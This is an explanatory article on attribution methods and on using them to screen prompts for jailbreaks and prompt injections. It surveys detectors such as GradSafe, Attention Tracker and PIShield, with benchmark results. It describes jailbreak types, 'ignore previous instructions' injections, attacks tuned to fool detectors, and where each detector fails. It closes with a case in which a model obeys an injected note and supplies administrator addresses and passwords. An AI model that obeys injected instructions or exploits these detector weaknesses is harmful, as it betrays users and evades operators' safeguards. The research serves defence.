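# Screening prompts by input attribution and tracing answers to training data

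## Attribution to the prompt and attribution to the training data

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answer to a request depends on the prompt and on the data it was trained on beforehand. Input attribution scores parts of the prompt by how much they contributed to a given output, and training data attribution does the same for training examples.

Input attribution is useful for screening prompts while a model is in service. Screening means deciding whether to let each request through, check it further or block it. A company that runs a chatbot wants to know, before an answer goes out, whether the prompt is a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse). It also wants to catch prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other material and meant to replace the user's request. Training data attribution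 is used afterwards, to trace where a wrong answer or a recurring fault came from. The two methods share much of their mathematics.

### Inside a language model

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) treat the transformer as the standard architecture for such models.

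A model's computation depends on its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the loss measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training computes gradients over many texts and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Taking the gradient with respect to the input instead, with the parameters fixed, shows how sensitive the output is to each token.

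The model turns tokens into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, by adding to the vector from the layer below. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations, for example to recognise harmful requests.

Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several attention heads work in parallel in a layer, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each as specialised in one type of retrieval. A head computes a weight for every token it can draw on, and these weights provide a readily available but doubtful attribution. According to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), attention is frequently unfaithful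 to how the model generates its text.

### The same question about different items

Both kinds of attribution start from the question of what the output would have been without a given item. In a prompt, the item may be a token, a sentence or a whole document. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the result as one score per input position, which is positive or negative if the method separates tokens that raised a prediction from tokens that lowered it. For training data, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as an estimate of how the output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example. The most literal method is leave-one-out, which removes one item and measures how the output changes.

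The one-parameter model y = wx can illustrate both kinds of attribution. Training chooses the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 5). That w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², so w = 15/6 = 2.5. For the query x = 3, made up of two parts with values 1 and 2, the model answers 7.5.

| Item removed | w afterwards | Answer | Change | Extra work |
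|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query part worth 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 | One evaluation |
| Query part worth 1 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | One evaluation |
| Training point (1, 5) | 2 | 6 | −1.5 | Refit, then one evaluation |
| Training point (1, 2) | 2.6 | 7.8 | +0.3 | Refit, then one evaluation |
| Training point (2, 4) | 3.5 | 10.5 | +3 | Refit, then one evaluation |

Measuring the effect of removing part of the query takes one more evaluation of the same model. Removing a training point changes the model, so measuring its effect requires a refit. Here the refit is a line of arithmetic, but a language model would need a separate, complete training run for each training example.

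Under the convention in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive influence score marks a training example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score marks one whose removal would raise it. In the table, removing (1, 5) would lower the answer, while removing either of the other two points would raise it.

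Leave-one-out can understate the influence of data points that have similar effects. In the same example, removing (1, 2) and (2, 4) together leaves only (1, 5), so w becomes 5 and the answer rises by 7.5 to 15. The rises from removing each point separately add up to only 3.3, because the other point partly compensates for each removal. The problem is worse when a training set contains many copies of a text, since deleting one copy may change almost nothing even if the copies together are the model's only source on the subject. Leave-one-out can miss an instruction that appears twice in a prompt for the same reason.

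Neural networks add a further difficulty because their training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In their review of the theory in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) list this randomness and the missed group effects among the reasons to doubt leave-one-out as a target, even when it can be computed exactly.

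### Perturbation, gradients and linear approximation

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for both problems into three families and argues that the methods differ mainly in what they score and much less in technique.

Perturbation is a simple approach that removes or alters part of the prompt or training data and measures how the output changes. On a prompt it needs only the model's outputs, so it suits outsiders, since companies that sell access to a model through an interface usually expose neither gradients nor attention weights. The computation grows with the number of items. The Shapley value from game theory, one way to correct for the group effect, requires far more computation because it averages the effect of adding an item over all possible subsets of the other items.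 The number of subsets doubles with every item, from eight for three items to more than a billion for thirty, so in practice researchers use a sample of them.

Gradient methods use the slope to estimate the effect of removing a part of the input, without removing it. This is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give scores for every token. In the example, the answer rises by 2.5 for each unit of x, so a part with a value of 2 should account for 5. That estimate is exact because the model is linear in x. In a deep network, the slope changes between a neutral baseline input and the real one, so Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, adds up the slopes along a path between them.

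For training data, the simplest gradient method computes the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the query, and measures how much they point in the same direction. If they do, a training step on the example also lowers the loss on the query. An influence function adds a correction for the curvature of the loss, which is roughly how much changing the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the training data. In the toy model, it predicts that removing (1, 5) lowers the answer by 1.25, but the true figure is 1.5. The method doesn't require refitting the model, but its estimate is too low here because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, which changes when a point is removed.

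Methods in the third family remove many items at random, record the outputs, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the output based on which items were present. Each item's weight is its score. LIME does this for the features of an input. Datamodels do it for training sets, where each observation used in the fit requires a training run. A weighted sum also cannot represent cases where two items matter only in combination.

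All attribution scores are estimates and need to be tested. For a prompt, researchers can do this with little compute by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and seeing whether the output changes. This check is worthwhile because Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which gradient scores for inputs did no better than random baselines. For training data, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes two common tests. In one, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict what the retrained models do. In the other, a retrieval test, they take facts whose supporting examples they already know and check whether those examples rank highest. The retrieval test takes much less compute, but it assumes that the model learned each fact from the text that states it.

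### Causing an answer and supporting it

That assumption conflates two meanings of "source", which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) separate in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports the output by stating or implying the same thing. A contributive source is a training example that helped produce the output. In their running example, a model is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer even if it went online after training ended, and it would corroborate the same answer from any other model. To show that the page contributed, one would have to compare the model with a counterpart trained without it.

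The result still depends on which difference one measures. In practice, training data attribution measures the change in loss, which reflects the probability the model assigns to the answer. Worledge and colleagues propose also looking at whether the new answer differs in meaning. By this standard, the missing page contributed if the counterpart answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answers "3,475,000 meters", however much the loss changed, because that means the same as the original answer.

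The two kinds of source can differ greatly in real data. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mention both entities of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many of the sentences that mention only one. For each of the 261 facts that the full model knew and the filtered model did not, they used influence functions to rank training sentences. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19% mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned just one.

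Part of this is an artefact of the ranking, which normalises gradients by length and so favours very short sentences. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." reached the top ten. The result may also partly reflect how models learn. Sentences that name one entity are far more common than sentences that name both, and a model can come to favour "Paris" as an answer because the word appears often in its training data. The filtering experiment is consistent with this, since it lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on the facts that its corpus supported. The models were small and the researchers trained with a single random seed, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems. But a list of influential texts can't replace a list of citations for someone who wants to check whether an answer is true.

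### How to judge a detector

Researchers judge a screening method by the mistakes it makes when deciding what to flag. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harmful items are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. With ten positive and ten negative items, the precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, it drops to 0.33, because only three of the nine flagged items are positive.

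Chatbot traffic is far more imbalanced than that. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. Its precision is about 8%, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false.

All of these figures shift with the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers who want a single number for all thresholds often use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A perfect detector also gets 1 here, but guessing gets the share of harmful items in the data, which is 0.5 if half are harmful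 and about 0.09 if there are ten harmless items for each harmful one. An AUPRC of 0.4 is therefore worse than guessing in the first case and well above it in the second.

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots for data in which positives are rare, and many papers repeat the advice as a rule. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUROC treats every false alarm alike, while AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of all items that score above it, so mistakes near the top of the ranking count more. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, not on how rare positives are. A team that can review only a few hundred prompts a day has good reason to care about the top of the ranking. If one missed attack would be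 a disaster, the harmful prompts with low scores matter most, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common over groups in which they are rare.

Neither area measures how well a detector performs at the threshold a company would use. Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%, measures this more directly.

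### Early work, 2017 to 2019

Influence functions are an old tool of robust statistics, the study of how far a few data points can sway a result. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. Retraining without each training example to measure its effect was too slow, so they used second-order optimisation techniques to estimate the effect from gradients and curvature. To test the estimates, they chose one digit that a simple classifier of handwritten digits got wrong, then retrained the classifier without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss on that digit matched closely. The theory assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the parameters, which is true for that classifier but generally not for neural networks.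 Koh and Liang argued that the estimates are still useful for neural networks.

In 2019, input attribution became a tool for screening images for adversarial changes, which are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong label. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used Integrated Gradients to find the pixels that contributed most to a label and then masked them. Ordinary images tended to keep their label and adversarial ones tended to lose it, apparently because the wrong label depended on a small number of pixels.

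Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, applied leave-one-out directly by masking each pixel in turn and recording how far the probability of the chosen label fell. They found that these scores were more widely spread in adversarial images and used the spread to detect such images. This failed on attacks that made the classifier confident in its error, so they extended the measurement to neurons in the network's middle layers.

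Yang and colleagues' results show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most adversarial images at a low false positive rate. Against a standard attack, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.995 on one combination of network and image set and 0.958 on another. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 86% of the adversarial images on the first combination and 7% on the second, where it needed a false positive rate of 10% to catch 88%. When they varied the strength of the attack, the AUROC fell to 0.840, still well above the rival detectors they tested. An attacker could also target the attribution scores. Jha and colleagues noted earlier work in which researchers altered images to change the attributions without changing the label.

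## GradSafe: comparing a prompt's gradient with those of harmful prompts

Researchers began using gradients to screen prompts for language models in 2024. One early method, *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), builds a jailbreak detector from four example prompts and an existing chat model, with no further training. Newer detectors outperform it, but its calculation is almost the same as the one others use to trace answers to training data.

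The method relies on the safety training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Making a model begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" requires changing its parameters in a way that undoes some of this training. Xie and colleagues therefore conjectured that the gradients for different harmful prompts would look alike in certain parts of the model. Replying "Sure" to a harmless prompt doesn't conflict with the training, so the gradients for harmless prompts should look different there.

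### From four prompts to a score

Two of the reference prompts are harmless requests, one for cake-making instructions and one for a story about pets. The two harmful ones are a request for fake news and a jailbreak that demands an answer without ethics. Xie and colleagues paired each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the seven billion parameters of the chat model Llama-2 7B.

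Most of those billions of numbers have nothing to do with safety. To find the ones that do, Xie and colleagues cut the gradient of each parameter matrix into rows, and separately into columns. This gave 2,498,560 slices, of which 1,359,872 were rows and 1,138,688 were columns. They compared slices by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

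For each slice, the average of the two harmful gradients serves as the reference. The filter computes the similarity of all four gradients to this reference, then subtracts the harmless prompts' average similarity from the harmful prompts' average. It keeps the slice if the gap is larger than 1. Here is a made-up slice with only two numbers, whose reference is (3.5, 3.5):

| Prompt | Gradient slice | Similarity to the reference |
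|---|---|---|
| Harmful, fake news | (4, 3) | 0.99 |
| Harmful, jailbreak | (3, 4) | 0.99 |
| Harmless, cake | (−4, 3) | −0.14 |
| Harmless, pets | (3, −4) | −0.14 |

The gap is 0.99 + 0.14 = 1.13, so the filter keeps this slice. If the harmless gradients were (4, −3) and (−3, 4), their similarity would be +0.14 and the gap would be 0.85, so the filter would drop the slice.

A threshold of 1 is strict. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, a slice passes only if the harmless gradients point, on average, away from the reference. A lower threshold would be risky because each harmful gradient makes up half of the average it is compared with. Even two unrelated gradients, equal in length and at right angles to each other, have a similarity of 0.71 to their own average. This may be why a threshold of 0.5 keeps 56% of the rows and 73% of the columns. A threshold of 1 keeps 11.8% of the rows and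 3.5% of the columns, or about 200,000 slices.

To screen a new prompt, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure" and computes the gradient, which takes a backward pass that ordinary answering does not need. It then averages the gradient's similarities to the stored references over all the kept slices and flags the prompt if the average is above 0.25.

### Results on ToxicChat and XSTest

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two public datasets. ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts from real users, half of them reserved for testing. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and tests whether models mistake safe requests for dangerous ones. The main comparison was with Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to recognise unsafe content. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, as well as AUPRC, because AUPRC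 can't be calculated for GPT-4 and Llama-2, which only answered "safe" or "unsafe".

| Detector | AUPRC, ToxicChat | AUPRC, XSTest | F1, ToxicChat | F1, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama-2, asked directly | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |

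GradSafe beat Llama Guard on both datasets, although both use the same underlying model. GPT-4 had a higher F1 than GradSafe on XSTest, which Xie and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 being a stronger model than Llama-2. They could not run GradSafe on GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients.

The precision and recall on XSTest imply that GradSafe caught 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts and flagged about 32 of the 250 safe ones, a false positive rate of 13%. When asked directly, Llama-2 flagged about 191 of the safe prompts, so its gradients held information about safety that its answers did not reflect. A 13% false positive rate would still be far too high for a chatbot with mostly harmless traffic, though ordinary requests may be easier to classify than XSTest's deliberately confusing ones.

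In a second version, Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the slice similarities, which raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. With 20% of the training data, the classifier did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it.

When Xie and colleagues removed the slice filter and treated the whole gradient as one vector, the AUPRC on ToxicChat fell from 0.755 to 0.633. On XSTest, replacing the reply "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the AUPRC only from 0.936 to 0.914, but replacing it with "I" lowered it to 0.687. Both a refusal and a helpful answer can begin with "I", so that reply does little to engage the safety training. With a version of Llama-2 that had not yet had safety training, the AUPRC dropped to 0.574, where guessing would give 0.44. The score therefore depends on what the model has learned to refuse, so a model with poor safety training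 would be worse at detecting harmful prompts.

The choice of harmful reference prompts also affects performance. With two drawn at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five, the average rose to 0.928 and the standard deviation halved. Changing the harmless prompts made almost no difference.

### The same comparison in TracIn

Four years earlier, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared gradients in much the same way for training data attribution. Its method, TracIn, estimates how much a training example changed the loss on a test example during training.

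*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives it from a single training step. A step on the training example changes the loss on the test example by about −η times the dot product of the two gradients, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The practical version of TracIn sums these dot products over several copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Like TracIn, GradSafe multiplies the gradients of two examples, but it uses only the finished model, divides out the lengths of the vectors and keeps only selected slices of the gradients. The main difference is that TracIn compares an output with the examples the model trained on, while GradSafe compares a prompt with two harmful prompts that need not have been in the training data. In TracIn's terms, a high GradSafe score suggests that a small training step towards answering "Sure" to the reference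 prompts would also make "Sure" a more likely answer to the new prompt. Xie and colleagues also proposed using the score to filter fine-tuning data, since a few harmful examples in it can undo a model's safety training.

### Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter

GradSafe takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters and gives one score for the whole prompt. Two related methods instead measure how sensitive the reply is to the prompt.

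In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) observe that a model may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. They therefore sample several replies, identify refusals by typical phrases, and define the refusal loss as the share of replies that are not refusals. The detector rejects the prompt if this loss is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more often than not.

Prompts that pass go through a second check. Hu and colleagues found that the refusal loss tends to change more steeply around harmful prompts than around harmless ones, so they reject prompts for which its gradient is large. Sampling replies and searching them for phrases are not smooth operations, so they estimate the gradient by adding a small random vector to the embedding of every token (the vector that represents it at the model's input), sampling new replies and recording how the refusal loss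 changes. With N replies per measurement and P random directions, one prompt takes up to N × (P + 1) replies, or 110 if both are ten. They use harmless prompts to set a threshold that keeps false positives below a chosen rate, such as 5%. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 76.7% to 25.7%.

Token Highlighter, which the same three researchers published in 2025, is input attribution in the strict sense. According to *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), it computes the gradient of the loss on an affirmative reply with respect to each token of the prompt. The tokens with the largest gradients most affect whether the model agrees to help, and Token Highlighter weakens them before the model answers.

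### Later tests

Wang and colleagues tested GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and seven other detectors on the newer Llama-3 8B with nine kinds of jailbreak. GradSafe missed 64% of the jailbreak prompts, and Gradient Cuff missed 27%. GradSafe's miss rate ranged from 4% for AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, to 99% for an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. GradSafe barely reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that produced harmful answers, from 23.7% without a detector to 22.4%, so Llama-3 would probably have refused most of the prompts it blocked anyway.

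The threshold may be part of the problem. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured GradSafe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. It was between 0.86 and 0.91 on Llama-3 8B, though against different attacks, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.96 on six older models and four kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues' own detector, which uses no gradients, beat GradSafe in all 24 combinations of those older models and attacks, in some cases by less than 0.01. It adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" to the prompt and measures the probability of the most likely first token of the reply, which tends to be lower for jailbreaks.

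In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GradSafe let 63% of jailbreak prompts through on Llama-3 8B, which is similar to Wang and colleagues' result. This is weak confirmation, since the two studies used largely the same test prompts. GradSafe also ran out of memory on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Vicuna-13B. Zhang, Hu and colleagues' own detector has a model grade the prompt on a numerical scale and reads the probabilities of the possible grades. It let 2.5% of jailbreak prompts through, with a false positive rate of 1.9%.

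The two sets of tests gave different results for Gradient Cuff. For ActorAttack, a jailbreak that spreads a request over several turns, Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the prompts got past Gradient Cuff on Llama-3 8B, while Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that 0.3% did. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also reported many false positives for Gradient Cuff, so a stricter threshold could explain the difference. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, both Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter let every jailbreak prompt through. The model gave almost no harmful answers, so Gradient Cuff's first check should have caught many of these prompts. Perhaps the model's refusals did not contain any of the phrases that the check looks for.

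*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) compared GradSafe with a simple detector that measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of harmless prompts. On LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, GradSafe reached an AUROC of 0.85 and the activation detector reached 0.99. The comparison favors the activation detector because the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the ones it had learned from. According to the paper, detectors based on this kind of distance often flag harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind.

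### Attacks that leave the first token unchanged

GradSafe and the detector from Chen and colleagues both depend on the very start of the reply, but an attacker cares about what comes later. If a harmful reply opens with the same word as a harmless one, that word's probability and gradient may reveal little about the attack.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, proved a version of this for images that carry hidden instructions in changes too small to notice. They considered the gradient of the first reply token's log-probability with respect to each piece of the image. If the model would begin its reply to the original image with "I", and the attacker's target reply also begins with "I", the gradients for the original and altered images differ only by a term that shrinks with the size of the alteration. The gradient for the altered image therefore mostly reflects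 why the model would say "I" anyway, and does little to identify which pieces of the image cause the harmful words that follow. To avoid this problem, they used the gradient of the length of the last layer's activation vector instead.

The proof does not cover GradSafe, which always uses "Sure" and takes gradients with respect to parameters. Text jailbreaks are also rarely small changes to a harmless prompt. Still, GradSafe's poor result with "I" fits the same explanation, and Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in first-token probabilities. Without the added instruction, detection using these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.17 on Vicuna-7B and 0.05 on Vicuna-13B against AutoDAN, far worse than guessing, because the jailbreaks made the model more confident in its first token than ordinary prompts did. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.80 and 0.94, respectively. But when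 Chen and colleagues optimised an attack against the complete detector on Vicuna-7B, its AUROC fell to 0.48.

Signs of a harmful request can persist inside the model even when its reply begins as the attacker wants. Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that successful jailbreaks suppress certain attention heads, mostly in early layers, while signals of harm in the middle layers remain. Suppressing eight of those heads in Llama-3 8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from about 0% to 95%. Their detector reads the remaining signals in a single forward pass, without gradients. Across ten datasets, it reached an average F1 of 0.888 on Llama-3 8B, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to detect harmful content.

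## Attention Tracker and the test of five internal signals

GradSafe needs a backward pass for every prompt. Attention Tracker detects prompt injections with almost no extra computation, because it uses the attention weights that a model already computes when it processes a prompt. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that combine an instruction, such as a request to classify the tone of a sentence, with data from elsewhere. They looked at attention from the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. With ordinary data, certain attention heads attend mostly to the instruction. When the data contain an injected instruction, these heads shift attention towards the injected one. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect.

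### Choosing the heads and scoring a prompt

In each head, the attention weights from the last token add up to 1, so the sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens is the instruction's share of that head's attention.

An injection barely affects most heads, so the first step is to find the ones it does affect. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a random word. They made an attacked copy of each sentence by adding an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the instruction's share of attention over the normal sentences and over the attacked ones. They kept a head if the normal mean minus four standard deviations was above the attacked mean plus four standard deviations.

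Suppose the instruction's share in one head averages 0.80 on normal sentences and 0.30 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The two bounds are 0.60 and 0.50, so the filter keeps the head. With a standard deviation of 0.07, the bounds would be 0.52 and 0.58, and the filter would drop it. In Llama-3 8B, the filter keeps 0.3% of the heads, or about three out of 1,024.

To screen a prompt, Attention Tracker averages the instruction's share of attention across the chosen heads. It flags the prompt if this average, the focus score, is below a threshold.

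Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that adds injections to tasks such as spam detection, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta trained on known attacks, reached 0.97 on the benchmark and 0.75 on the deepset data. With Llama-3 8B, using only the chosen attention heads instead of all of them raised the AUROC on the deepset data from 0.821 to 0.986.

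The deepset test favoured Attention Tracker. Its prompts have no separate instruction, so Hung and colleagues added "Say xxxxxx" to each, an instruction that closely resembles the one they had used to choose the heads. With other instructions, the AUROC on their smallest model ranged from 0.893 to 0.972, compared with 0.979 for "Say xxxxxx".

### Attention weight and causal contribution

An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a token, but not how much the token changes the output. The head multiplies the weight by a vector computed from the token's activation, so a large weight on a small vector adds little. Later layers may also cancel what the head adds or leave it unused.

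Experiments on earlier, smaller models support this caution. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed a model's output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention only noisily predicts an input's importance. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, dispute the formal arguments against attention as an explanation and isolate a part of the attention matrix that does have a causal role in predictions. Their claim concerns a processed version of the weights, though, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) still finds that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance.

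Hung and colleagues found that types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction. This correlation does not show that distraction causes a model to obey an injection. Researchers could test that by forcing the chosen heads to attend to the original instruction and seeing whether the model stops obeying the injection. A detector can rely on a correlation, but only if it holds for new kinds of prompt. Ablation-based guards such as CausalArmor test causation more directly, by removing suspect text and measuring the change.

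### Long documents and fixed thresholds

A long document gives the heads more tokens to attend to, so the instruction's share of attention might fall without any attack. Hung and colleagues tested this and found only a slight decline. But Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *PIShield* that Attention Tracker flagged 99% and 98% of the harmless prompts in two datasets of long documents, and none of those in four datasets of short texts. It also missed between 53% and 100% of the attacks in the short texts. The threshold was evidently too high for long documents and too low for short ones. Even among the four short datasets, Zou and colleagues found no single threshold that kept both false alarms and missed attacks low. A detector with this problem can still have a high AUROC on each dataset, because AUROC compares prompts only with others in the same test.

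Other detectors have trouble with length too. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that the detectors it tested on long contexts either flagged many harmless prompts or missed many attacks.

Zou and colleagues' own detector, PIShield, is a probe, the kind of detector that Google and Anthropic have developed for Gemini and Claude. It reads the activation of the last token at one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with an added instruction, some of them thousands of words long. On average, it flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts and missed 1.4% of attacks.

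PIShield is normally given only the outside text, without the user's request, and checks whether it contains an instruction. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore flag harmless instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar tool that returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity" to a writing assistant. The advice is an instruction, but it serves the user's task. The paper's detector, also called AlignSentinel, therefore distinguishes text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with an instruction that supports it, and text with no instruction.

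Jia and colleagues criticise Attention Tracker for averaging a few heads and comparing the result with one threshold, which discards most of the information in the attention weights. In their tests across eight application areas, Attention Tracker missed 49% to 95% of attacks placed in the user's message and 1% to 49% of those placed in a tool's output.

AlignSentinel instead records, in each attention head, how strongly each token of the suspect text attends to each token of the instruction that should take precedence. A small neural network classifies the text from these numbers. Its error rates were at most 1% in every area. A simpler version that averages over token pairs within each head did about as well, so the gain may come mainly from keeping the heads separate and training a classifier on them.

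The comparison favours AlignSentinel, because it had been trained on other applications from the same benchmark. On a different benchmark, with Qwen3-8B and conflicting rules in the user's message, the full version missed 4% of attacks and the simpler one missed 14%. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar change to Attention Tracker, replacing its threshold with a trained linear classifier.

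### Five signals on the same attacks

Most of these tests measure whether a detector can tell that an injection is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) also examined whether the model had obeyed it. The paper compared five methods on two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each.

Every prompt had the same format, with the user's request after the label "Task:" and the outside text after "External content:", so the format alone could not distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged each response twice, and a further pass settled unclear cases and disagreements. An attack counted as successful only if the response materially carried out the injected instruction, so quoting or refusing it did not count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on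 Gemma.

Besides Attention Tracker and PIShield, the comparison included a probe by Dong and colleagues that detects whether an agent has just read an injection. Role Confusion, a method based on work by Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the activations for the outside text resemble those for system instructions, which come from an application's developer. The fifth method, Anthropic's J-lens, translates activations into words the model might go on to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier to recognise attacks from those words.

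The table gives the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

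Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was best at detecting failed ones. When successful and failed attacks were scored together, their AUROCs on Qwen were nearly the same, at 0.794 for Attention Tracker and 0.793 for PIShield.

### Recognising an attack and obeying it

Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by distinguishing recognition from influence. They say a model recognises an attack if its activations represent the text as suspicious or as conflicting with the task, and an attack influences the model if the injected text shapes the response. An obvious attack may be easy to recognise and therefore easy to refuse, while a subtle one may be recognised less strongly and still succeed.

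In one of their examples, Qwen resisted meeting notes that told it to ignore all previous instructions and enter an "unrestricted expert mode". In another, a support ticket about travel expenses contained an internal note asking for administrator addresses and account names instead of a summary. Qwen obeyed the note and supplied likely addresses and default passwords.

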